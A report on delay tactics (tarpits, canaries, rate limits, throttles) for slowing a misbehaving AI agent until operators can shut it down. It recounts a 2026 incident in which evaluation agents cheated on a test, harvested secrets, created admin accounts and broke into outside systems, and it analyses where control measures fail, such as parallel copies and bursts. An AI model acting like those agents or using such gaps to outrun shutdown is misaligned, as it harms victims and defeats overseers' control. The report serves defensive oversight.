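# Slowing or occupying a misbehaving AI agent until it can be shut down

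## What delay tactics are and where they come from

Delay tactics slow or occupy an AI agent that is acting against the organisation running it, so that people have time to shut it down. Most come from network defence, where administrators used them on spammers, worms and human intruders well before AI agents existed.

Suppose a company has an agent tidy up its cloud accounts overnight, and the agent begins copying passwords and access keys that have nothing to do with the job. An alert goes out, but the engineer who can stop the agent needs twenty minutes to wake up, log in, work out what is happening and act. If the agent takes ten seconds over each action, it gets through 120 actions in that time. If it is slowed to one action every two minutes, it gets through ten. Slowing the agent gives it fewer chances to do damage before the engineer can stop it, though a single action may be enough.

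### How an agent works and what it takes to stop one

In this report, an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then produces text specifying an action, such as running a command or fetching a web page. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Each such action is a tool call. Tools can give an agent a wide range of abilities. A 2026 OpenAI technical report on a security incident lists a command shell, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer among the tools available to agents in the company's research environment. The loop continues until the model treats the task as finished, someone ends it, or the agent uses up its budget, which may limit steps, money, time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

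The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and has the right to stop it. Halting the process ends the loop, so the model makes no further choices. But a key the agent has already copied elsewhere keeps working until someone revokes it, and halting the process does not end a scheduled job, a rented server or a second agent that the first one started. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, responders spent the first hours ending six pods (bundles of running software) and removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Nine days later, the company found and shut down one more version from the same family of models. Pausing the main loop does not slow any of these things, which is a reason to pause it early, before they accumulate.

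Detection time runs from the first harmful step until an alert reaches a responder. Response time runs from that alert until the agent can no longer act. The engineer's twenty minutes are response time, so they don't include anything the agent did before the alert.

### The tactics, and what sets delay apart

A rate limit caps how many actions, tokens or bytes a program may use per unit of time, and throttling means imposing such a limit. A tarpit is a service that answers very slowly or never finishes, in order to waste the time of whoever uses it.

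Other tactics rely on pretence. A decoy is any fake file, credential, service or system with no legitimate use. A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender builds for intruders to attack, and then monitors. The security researcher Lance Spitzner defined it in *Honeypots* (2003) as a resource whose value lies in its "unauthorized or illicit use", and concluded that almost any contact with it is suspicious because nobody has a proper reason to touch it. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake access key, whose only purpose is to raise an alert when something touches it. A decoy task is harmless work that an operator gives an agent to keep it busy, which is possible only because the operator assigns the agent's work.

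Some of these tactics barely delay the agent. A canary may slow it by only a second or two and still be worth having for the alert. A rate limit can slow it by hours, but raises an alert only if someone has set it up to. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency, has separate entries for effects that are easy to confuse. Delaying a threat means increasing the time it needs before it causes harm, and NIST expects the adversary to still get what it wanted, but late. Detecting a threat means discovering that it is under way or about to be, and how far this limits the damage depends on the response. Blocking corresponds roughly to what NIST calls preempting and negating, which stop the harmful step from occurring or from having an effect. Decoys fall mostly under another entry, deceiving, which leads the adversary to waste effort and reveal itself.

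In the example, a fake key among the real ones would reveal the copying. A rule that refuses access to the key store would block it, and a two-minute pause before each tool call would delay it. The agent stops only when the engineer halts the process and revokes the keys. An operator who can block a harmful step has little reason to slow it down. Delay is for cases where nobody yet knows which steps are harmful, or whether the alert is genuine, and a hard block would disrupt legitimate work.

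### From slow mail servers to AI agents

In August 1986 an intruder got into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll and his colleagues decided to watch him rather than lock him out. As Stoll recounted in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), the man seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes, so telephone technicians could trace him only as far as a German city. The laboratory wrote fake memos about a missile-defence programme, left them on an obscure machine and set alarms on them. The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. The operators could also slow him by adding noise to the line when he went after sensitive files, or disconnect him at once if he began deleting things. The laboratory thus already had the bait, alarms, slowed connection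 and cut-off used in delay tactics, but it used the extra time to trace the intruder rather than to shut him out, and one curious man's behaviour is weak evidence of how long software would stay occupied.

Mail providers adopted delay because spammers have to reach a great many addresses. When Microsoft offered tarpitting for its own mail software in 2004, it explained that most such abuse depends on quick answers from the server. *Distributed Tarpitting* (Hunter, Terry and Judge, 2003), from the Irish provider eircom.net, describes a server that answers more slowly the more a sender sends. In its worked example, a sender who can manage five recipients a second gets the first thousand through in under four minutes. The server then waits one second before each answer, and adds another second for every further hundred recipients. On those figures, the second thousand takes about an hour and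 a half.

The Irish system is a useful precedent because its designers allowed for doubt about whether a sender was legitimate. A long delay could trigger an alert to the operations staff, who then either blocked the sender or lifted the delay. If the sender turned out to be legitimate, its mail had been slowed but not stopped. An operator with an ambiguous alert about an AI agent is in much the same position, and a pause is easier to reverse than a shutdown.

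Tom Liston wrote the LaBrea tarpit in 2001, while the Code Red worm, a self-spreading program, was constantly scanning his network. Liston recalls in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea* that most of the ways he could think of to stop the infected machines were illegal, but he could slow them down. LaBrea answers connections to a network's unused addresses and keeps the connecting machine waiting. In an immediate reply to the announcement on a mailing list for network operators, Greenwell (2001) dismissed the idea and predicted that someone would simply add a timeout to the worm.

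He was right, at least for mail. Linux Magazine reported in 2007 that most bulk mailers had adopted aggressive timeouts, which left stand-alone mail tarpits relatively ineffective. It said tarpits were more useful in front of a real mail server, where they slow the traffic to it. That distinction probably matters more for agents than it did for spammers. A spammer's program kept waiting until a programmer rewrote it, but an agent can give up on a slow service and try something else within the same run, though this is harder when it needs that service.

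Honeypots combined delaying an attacker with watching him. Spitzner described a human attacker who wastes time and resources on a false system while the organisation, which has already noticed him, uses that time to respond and stop him. In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on an intrusion detection mailing list that the bait could be an account or a document instead of a whole machine, and proposed the word "honeytokens". An article published by Symantec noted that honeytokens, the forerunners of today's canaries, would expose employees who opened files they had no authority to see.

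The idea came to AI largely as a way to detect misbehaving agents. A post on an AI safety forum proposed honeypots for rogue agents, meaning agents that run with no operator in control. The bait would be services that such an agent would value highly but a business would hardly value at all, such as computing power rented without an identity check. Defenders would set some crude traps and some subtle ones to get a rough measure of how capable the agents in circulation had become. The author also expected some delay, because agents aware of possible honeypots would spend resources avoiding them, and suggested in passing that defenders might quietly move a captured agent into a simulation instead of deleting it. The post included no experiment, and its author conceded that a far more capable system would probably see through the traps. A commenter worried that the discussion itself would end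 up in the training data of future models.

OpenAI included a version of the idea in its plan of action after the July 2026 incident. The plan adds "deception-based tripwires" to the company's research environment as one of several new detection mechanisms. OpenAI is also developing tools that would let responders halt evaluation runs by type of workload, agent or task. The tripwires should alert responders sooner, and the halting tools should help them respond faster. Neither slows the agent between the alert and the shutdown, as delay tactics would.

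### Attacking agents and misbehaving agents

An attacking agent is one that an outsider, or a tester acting as one, has told to break into a defender's systems. A misbehaving agent acts against its own operator's instructions or interests, whatever the cause. Most measurements of delay come from attacking agents, because security researchers can run one on a test network and time it. An operator's own agent differs from these in several ways, so the measurements could overstate or understate how long the same tactics would delay it.

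AI agents misbehave for various reasons. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post by a network-security engineer, describes an agent with too much access that sweeps up credentials because nothing prevents it, one that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document, and one whose model or surrounding software someone has tampered with. A model may also misbehave with no outsider involved. In 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour, but staff noticed it during limited, monitored use. They were able to pause access to the model because it belonged to OpenAI.

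A defender facing an attacking agent controls only what the agent meets on the network. The agent runs on someone else's computers, under instructions the defender cannot see, and its owner can restart it, run more copies or raise its budget. By contrast, an agent's own operator controls its compute, instructions and credentials. The operator can insert a wait between tool calls, assign a decoy task, or replace the agent's key with one that grants less access, all without deceiving the agent about its surroundings. The operator loses much of this advantage once the agent has a working copy of itself or a stolen key outside the machines the operator controls.

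Decoys work less well against an agent that already knows its environment. An attacking agent usually has to explore an unfamiliar system, which leads it into decoys, but an operator's own agent may have spent weeks in the same code and documents. Security researchers met this problem with employees long ago. In a conference abstract also titled *Honeypots*, Spitzner called the trusted individual who knows the organisation from inside one of the most dangerous threats, and one that honeypot research had neglected. Someone who already knows where the real data is has no need to search and may never come near a fake server. A fake credential placed along the agent's ordinary path is more likely to catch it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* takes this approach and states its limit: "It detects, it doesn't prevent."

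Mistakes also do more harm when the agent is the operator's own. An intruder on the network has no legitimate work to interrupt, so the defender can waste its time freely. The operator's agent is presumably doing something useful, and the over-privileged one in the blog post may touch a planted key while gathering context, with no harmful aim. The operator then has to decide whether to slow down work it is paying for based on a single alert.

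## How much delay a shutdown needs

A slowdown has to last until someone stops the agent, so the delay an operator needs depends mostly on how quickly its staff notice, decide and act. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this as a formula in a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then in a book, *Time Based Security* (1999).

### The time inequality

Schwartau compares three lengths of time. P is protection time, or how long the defences hold an attacker up. D is the time it takes to detect him, and R is the time it takes to react. The defence works if

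P > D + R

and otherwise the attacker finishes first.

In a later article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop. The window can't stop a robber with a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers allow two minutes for the police to arrive, so they have 121 seconds inside. Schwartau calls this the exposure time, which equals D + R when P is zero. The owner can then ask how much jewellery a robber could carry off in two minutes.

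Schwartau does the same sum for a computer network. A very good detection system notices the attack in ten seconds. It then takes two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to get to where they can act, and two to fix the problem. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, nearly all of it taken up by the human response. An agent that takes ten seconds per action could take 55 actions in that time. Schwartau admits that five minutes is generous, and that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. He counts notification as part of the reaction, whereas the earlier definition includes it in detection time, but the total is the same.

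Schwartau set P, the time a protection holds, to zero for networks because nobody knew how long a firewall or a password would last. Writing in *Times Higher Education*, Schwartau argued for faster detection and reaction, so that defenders could rely less on protection they couldn't measure. Delay tactics are easier to measure than firewalls, because an operator can time the same agent with and without a tarpit and get at least a rough value for P.

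His magazine article leaves out insiders, though, and an operator's own agent is an insider. An intruder has to spend time getting access that the agent may already have. If the agent has the password to a customer database, it can delete the database in one tool call, and P is close to zero unless something delays that call.

### Delay counts only after the alarm

People who guard nuclear material plan with the same three quantities, but they count delay only from the moment the intruder is detected. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the principle of timely detection, which requires the guards' response time to be shorter than the time the intruder still needs after the first alarm. Barriers he passed before the alarm don't help the guards, because they had not yet begun to respond. The US National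 Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) lists "delay after detection" first among its principles for barriers. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, counts the total delay from the first point of detection and recommends that it equal the guards' response time.

In Schwartau's terms, the same inequality can be rearranged as P − D > R. It is easy to make the mistake of placing a tarpit where the agent meets it before tripping the alarm. An obstacle there adds the same amount to P and D, so P − D doesn't change and the responders get no extra time.

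*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military building standard, gives times for each stage of a break-in. An intruder needs 8 to 10 seconds to climb the fence, some time to cross open ground, one to two minutes to get through an outer door, window or wall, two to four minutes to get through a hardened inner door, and three minutes to do what he came for. The standard puts the total at 8 minutes and 39 seconds. Suppose the guards need five minutes to arrive, and take the middle of each range. An alarm on the fence leaves them more than eight minutes, and a contact that sounds when the outer door opens leaves about six. A contact on the inner door leaves only three, so the guards arrive too late. Aragon calls the outer door in this example the critical detection point, the last place on the route where an alarm still comes in time. A higher fence would not change that point, because it delays the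 intruder only before he reaches the outer door.

The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose a harmful course of action takes ten tool calls of one minute each, and the sixth call trips a canary. Responders then have four minutes to stop the agent. If a tarpit stretches each of the first six calls to ten minutes, the alert arrives after an hour instead of six minutes, and responders still have four minutes. If the operator instead throttles the agent when the alert arrives, so that each of the last four calls takes ten minutes, responders have forty. A permanent cap on the agent's speed would also give them forty minutes, but it would slow all the agent's legitimate work.

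Slowing the agent from the start does help, however, when the timing of alerts doesn't depend on the agent's progress, such as when someone reads the logs every hour. Detection then takes just as long, but the agent gets less done in that time.

Aragon shows that a site can fail because the alarm comes late, the barriers are too weak, or the guards are too slow. He also requires timely detection on every path an intruder might take, which is hard to achieve with an agent that has a command shell and general-purpose tools. For example, a slow, closely watched key store won't delay or detect an agent that finds the same key in an old configuration file.

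### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the main victim of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and looked for the answers elsewhere, partly because some tasks may have had no solution. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

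| Date (2026) | Events and decisions |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders open a security incident, take the affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
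| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion |
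| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

The first stop came 22 days after the first alert, and eight and a half days after agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face in the early morning of 11 July. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, reported that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages. A tarpit would have had to hold all of them for more than a week. The agents were much faster than the response. By OpenAI's account, they took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

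Slow detection was also not the main problem at first. Responders investigated the alert of 27 June and correctly traced it to the evaluation, but judged that the run could go on. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) counts this among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Aragon measures a site's detection partly by how likely its staff are to assess an alarm correctly, and here that assessment failed. Slowing the agents after that alert would have given responders more time to shut them down, but they had decided to let the run continue.

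When the responders acted on 5 July, their leaders did not know what the internal team had seen in late May or why messages between agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The responders fixed the flaws they had found, and the evaluations restarted two days later. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

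Delay might have helped on 19 July, when the response took hours instead of days. The alert came at 12:03, and the first stop came five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. If OpenAI had cut the agents to a third of their speed at 12:03, and every step had slowed equally, they would have reached the secrets at about 20:00, well after the first stop. But at 12:03 nobody knew that the alert came from evaluation agents, so OpenAI would have had to slow a large part of its research environment on suspicion.

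### OpenAI's new targets

OpenAI has since set itself time limits. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported them on 18 August, and the technical report repeats them with some detail. A monitoring system should notify the safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are to pause the training run or evaluation.

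The second limit probably matters more than the first, because it changes what happens when responders are unsure. On 27 June they knew that the activity was real and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to let it continue, and given what OpenAI says they found, they could not have done so.

Both limits are goals, and staff can act sooner. Only the most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and those responders may end an experiment immediately. But the first 30 minutes start when the monitor detects something, which may be long after the first harmful step. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, responding within an hour would have been fast enough. But the claim is hard to rely on because it is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and during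 the investigation the company used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching these kinds of behaviour. A different kind of misbehaviour could go unnoticed for longer.

How much an agent can do in an hour varies widely. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds across all the agents. At that rate, they would take about 300 actions in the hour that OpenAI's targets allow.

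Tests of attacking agents suggest that an hour is far too long when the target is close at hand. In June 2026 Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran agents based on ten models against a test environment in Amazon's cloud. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), a summary of the results, gives the average time to gain administrator rights as 14 minutes over 951 runs. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a Tracebit post from July, gives the same figure as the average time the top models took to carry out a critical action. The descriptions differ slightly, so it is unclear which runs the 14 minutes cover. On either reading, the agents finished on average before OpenAI's first 30 minutes would be up.

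In that benchmark, a canary raised the alert first in 95.9 per cent of the runs that reached administrator rights, with a median of eight minutes left before the first critical action. Under the principle of timely detection, responders can count only those eight minutes. Even if the alert reached them instantly, they would need the agent slowed nearly fourfold just to have the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for a decision.

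An operator's own agent could be faster than this, since it may already have the access that Tracebit's agents had to gain. It could also be slower, because Tracebit's test environment had exploitable weaknesses built in and its agents were looking for them from the first minute. OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's internal data because they had to find their own way in.

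### A worked example

If an operator adopts OpenAI's limits and needs five more minutes to halt the process and revoke its keys, the total is 30 + 30 + 5 = 65 minutes, assuming the monitor detects the first harmful step immediately.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) describes a puzzle that raised one model's average time to its first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes. With a 65-minute response, the agent would still reach that objective about 34 minutes before the shutdown, compared with 61 minutes without the puzzle. The puzzle slowed the agent by a factor of just under eight, but a factor of about 16 would be needed to delay the objective until the shutdown.

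If software halts the agent two minutes after its first harmful step, no delay tactic is needed in the average case, because the unslowed agent needs 4.0 minutes on average. Two minutes is plausible for an automatic stop. Tracebit says in a product announcement that the median time to an agent's first contact with a canary in the June benchmark was under two minutes, so a stop triggered directly by the canary would have come that early in at least half the runs. Using such a stop on the operator's own agent would interrupt some legitimate work.

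In this example, the operator gains far more by automating the first response than by slowing the agent down. But a slowdown too small to cover an hour of human deliberation may still be enough to make a fast automatic stop dependable.

### Why the average is not enough

Stopping the agent after two minutes will sometimes be too late, even if it needs four minutes on average to do the damage, because some runs take less than two minutes.

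A simple model gives an idea of how often. Suppose the agent's chance of succeeding in the next minute is always the same, however long it has been trying. Its times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the chance that it has succeeded by time t is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time. With an average of 4.0 minutes, the agent has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding within two. The table gives the chance that one agent reaches its objective before the stop, and how long its average time would have to be for the operator to hold that chance down to 5 per cent.

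| Time until the stop | Unslowed agent (average 4.0 minutes) | Slowed agent (average 31.2 minutes) | Average time needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 39% | 6% | 39 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 92% | 27% | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 65 minutes | almost 100% | 88% | 21 hours |

The slowdown that was far too small for a 65-minute response cuts the agent's chance of succeeding from 39 to 6 per cent when the response takes two minutes. The last column is more useful for planning. In this model, an operator who wants to stop the agent 19 times out of 20 needs the agent's average time to be about 20 times as long as the response. If the two times were equal, the agent would succeed in 63 per cent of runs.

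The model overestimates the agent's chance of success in the first few seconds, because a real attack takes several steps and hardly any run succeeds that quickly. It may also be wrong later on, for instance if an agent that has been stuck for an hour is less likely to succeed than one that has just started.

Tracebit's October tests show the same thing without assuming any shape for the distribution. After five minutes, 41 of 71 baseline runs had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs that had all nine of Tracebit's techniques in place. By the end of the two hours, the counts were 70 of 71 and 13 of 70. Stopping every run at five minutes would have been soon enough for all the runs with the techniques, but for fewer than half of the baseline runs. An operator can look up its own response time on a curve like this to find the share of agents that would reach an objective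 before shutdown, which it can't do with an average.

Tracebit calls its five-minute comparison exploratory and excludes runs that ended in refusals or technical failures. There were no successes in 70 runs, but a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent could plausibly produce that result.

Averages can also mislead because Tracebit calculates the average time to a first objective only from the runs that reached one. A tactic that stopped the slowest agents from reaching any objective would remove their long times from the average, and could make it look as if the tactic had sped up the others. This does not affect the puzzle in the worked example, because all ten runs succeeded.

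The operator's response times vary too. A team might stop the agent in ten minutes nine times out of ten, but take eight hours the tenth time because the alert came at night. Against an agent that always needs an hour, this team would fail one time in ten, even though its average response time is 57 minutes. Slowing the agent so that it needs two hours would not help in the tenth case, but hiring someone for the night shift would, as would an automatic pause when nobody answers. OpenAI says it is building such a pause.

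### Parallel copies

The discussion so far has assumed a single agent. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. It considers wasting their time less valuable than preventing them from reaching their goal, and the arithmetic supports that ranking.

Take ten copies of the slowed agent, each with exponentially distributed times averaging 31.2 minutes, and suppose they work independently. The chance that any one copy is still unsuccessful at time t is e^(−t/31.2). The chance that all ten are is that number multiplied by itself ten times:

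e^(−10t/31.2) = e^(−t/3.12)

With ten copies, the time to the first success again follows an exponential distribution, now with an average of 3.12 minutes. That is shorter than the average for a single copy with no delay. Eight copies are enough to cancel the delay from the puzzle. The two-minute automatic stop fails 47 per cent of the time against ten copies, compared with 6 per cent against one copy facing the same puzzle.

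In practice, copies are rarely independent. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a trap that fools one for half an hour will probably fool the rest. Ten copies might then do little better than one. Copies that exchange information can do better than the formula predicts, because once one discovers something, the others don't have to search for it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had a universal way of cheating on ExploitGym within four hours. They also sometimes got in each other's way.

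The formula breaks down for large numbers of copies because every attack has some minimum duration. With 1,200 copies it predicts a first success after 1.6 seconds, which is less time than many single tool calls take. Suppose a different puzzle also averages 31.2 minutes, but 25 of those minutes are unavoidable and the rest is a variable part averaging 6.2. The two puzzles would delay a single copy by the same amount on average, but ten copies would need 25.6 minutes for the first success instead of 3.1. An operator choosing between tactics should therefore look at the fastest runs to estimate the minimum duration, since adding copies shortens only the variable part.

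Copies also trip alarms sooner, since any of the ten may touch a canary. In the simple model, the first alarm and the first success both come in a tenth of the time. If the alarm instantly halted every copy, running more of them would give the agents no advantage. Copying helps them because a human team takes 35 minutes to get from the alarm to the stop, however many agents it faces. The stop also has to reach every copy.

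An operator can limit how many agents it runs, at least until those agents start others. It can also make all of them share one allowance of actions, so starting more copies would not increase the total.

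## Limiting how fast the agent can act

An operator that gives its agents a fixed allowance of actions needs a rule for distributing that allowance. Computer networks usually use the token bucket, an algorithm that allows short bursts of activity but limits the average rate.

### The token bucket

Each token in the bucket permits one action, or one byte if the limit applies to data. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model writes. The operator sets the refill rate r, which is how many tokens are added per unit of time, and the burst size b, which is the most tokens the bucket can hold.

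1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. New permits arrive at the rate r. Any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost.
3. When the agent requests an action, the limiter checks the bucket. If it finds a permit, it removes it and lets the action through.
4. If the bucket is empty, the limiter either refuses the request or holds it until the next permit arrives.

In a period of length t, the agent can use the b permits saved up at the start and the rt permits that arrive along the way. The most actions it can take is therefore

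b + rt

rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose the operator gives the earlier agent, which takes 120 actions in twenty minutes, a bucket of 20 permits that refills at one a minute. For the first four minutes the agent runs at full speed, using six permits a minute and getting one back, and takes 24 actions. After that, it must wait for each permit, so it takes 16 more actions in the remaining 16 minutes. The total is 40, which matches the formula.

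Half of those 40 actions come from the burst. A generous burst size suits legitimate work, because an agent may open a dozen files at the start of a task and then spend several minutes writing. But it also lets the agent do, at full speed, any harm that takes no more than 20 actions. An operator who lowers the refill rate after an alert should also empty the bucket, because otherwise the agent can still use the actions it has saved.

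In step 4, the limiter can either refuse a request or hold it. If it refuses, the agent gets an error and can immediately try something else. If it holds the request, the agent has to wait, and the operator can watch the backlog for signs of trouble.

### The virus throttle

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard Labs used such a backlog to catch computer worms. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. An ordinary machine makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

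*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. The throttle keeps a list of the five machines contacted most recently and lets connections to them through immediately. Once the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue. Every second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, together with any others to the same machine, and that machine replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all further connections.

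The throttle barely affected ordinary use. In *Virus Throttling*, Williamson, Twycross and colleagues (2003) ran it on three people's connections for two months. About 98 per cent of some 82,000 connections went through without delay. The longest delay was five seconds, which happened once, and the users noticed nothing. Three users is a small sample, but the queue of delayed connections never held more than five, far below the 100 that would have cut a user off.

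The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast worm for its time, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. The researchers also wrote a harmless test worm that could run at different speeds.

| New connections attempted per second | Time until the throttle stopped the worm | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 seconds | 104 |
| 5 | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
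| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |

The slower worms did better because they filled the throttle's queue more slowly. Each second, a worm that attempts s connections a second adds s to the queue and the throttle removes one, so the queue reaches 100 after roughly 100/(s − 1) seconds. If the worm attempts one connection a second or fewer, the queue never reaches 100.

The throttle also had to be on most machines to make a difference. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in about 20 minutes when none had the throttle, and was no slower when half had it. With the throttle on every machine, the worm did not spread at all. The two papers differ on what happened when 12 machines had it. *Virus Throttling* reports that Nimda took about an hour to infect the whole network, while Twycross and Williamson found that it had still not done so after 70 minutes.

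Hewlett-Packard later released the throttle as a product, as eWeek reported. How well it would work on an AI agent depends on the agent's job. The researchers warned that web crawlers and network scanners look like infected machines because they contact many different machines quickly. An agent doing web research would look much the same. An agent that makes one tool call at a time and waits for the result has at most one request in the queue, so its backlog would not trigger the alarm unless it ran a script or made many calls at once. For such an agent, the operator could instead measure how much of its time it spends waiting for permits.

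### What an operator can throttle

The virus throttle worked because it limited something that worms need but ordinary users mostly don't. An operator can look for a similar difference between harmful and legitimate behaviour in its own agent.

| What the operator limits | Harm it slows | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Model output speed | Anything the agent has to work out or write step by step | Every task takes longer |
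| Tool calls | Long series of small steps, such as exploring a network | Coding and testing slow down, because they need many quick calls |
| Outbound bytes | Theft of large files | Backups and large uploads take longer |
| New destinations | Scanning for other machines and spreading to them | Web research and software installation slow down |
| Privileged requests | Collecting secrets, creating administrator accounts, mass deletion | Little in routine work, but urgent repairs may have to wait |
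| New agents | Rapid growth in the number of copies | Jobs split among many agents start slowly |

Slowing the model's output is the crudest of these methods. An agent that writes 600 tokens before each action acts every ten seconds at 60 tokens a second, but only every ten minutes at one token a second. However, a script the agent has already started still runs at its usual speed, and an operator that rents its model from another company may be unable to change the output speed. Such an operator can still add a wait before each tool call, much as Tracebit, the decoy vendor, has paced attacking agents' requests in tests.

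A limit on tool calls has a similar gap, because one command can carry out thousands of operations. In an April 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic mentions two incidents in which its model Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. If the deletions came from a single command, a limit on tool calls would not have prevented them. A limit of ten deletions an hour in the software that manages the cluster would have left most of the jobs running. An operator should therefore count the agent's calls and also count operations at the service that carries them out.

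What the limiter counts on the network matters just as much. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long (Ször and Perriot, 2003, *Slamdunk*). It sent about 850 copies of itself a second, or roughly 320 kilobytes, so a limit of one megabyte a second on outbound data would not have slowed it. A version of the virus throttle stopped it in 0.02 seconds, before any copy got out, because Slammer sent each copy to a new address.

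Privileged requests are probably the best place for a tight limit, since most agents seldom need to make them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were reading 956 of the company's stored secrets almost three hours before the first stop. A limit of one secret a minute would have held them to about 174 before that stop. The benefit would have depended on which secrets they read first, because an agent that can see the names of the secrets may start with the most valuable ones.

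Anthropic goes further for access to its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. By April 2026, holders of privileged cloud accounts also had to log in again every hour. Requiring a second person's approval means access can be granted only as fast as people can review requests, and reviewers can refuse. Reviewing requests takes staff time, and people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them closely.

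A limit on starting new agents keeps their number much lower if all agents share it than if each has its own. If each agent may start one more every hour, the number doubles hourly, and a single agent becomes 1,024 in ten hours. If they all share an allowance of one new agent an hour, there are 11 after ten hours.

### Anthropic's limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data is unusually well suited to protecting model weights because the files are so large. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. It called them more experimental than its other new security measures. The company wanted eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much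 of the rest of its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. Security systems could detect the thief's unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its detection and response.

Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to its own models. In its February 2026 risk report, it said that the controls would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy its weights out and make an attempt easier to catch, for example because employees watch for jobs that use an unusual amount of bandwidth. The April report describes the controls as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". Neither report backs these expectations with a measured delay.

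It is also uncertain how far the protection extends to a model working inside the company. Anthropic designed its security programme to stop unsophisticated insiders and most non-state attackers. The programme does not cover insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. According to the April report, the company occasionally gives Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is.

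In 2025 Anthropic saw bandwidth limits as a step towards keeping model weights on networks with no outside connection. By the May 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it had become sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one or two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of the work. Anthropic may therefore have to rely on limits on outbound data for longer than it first expected.

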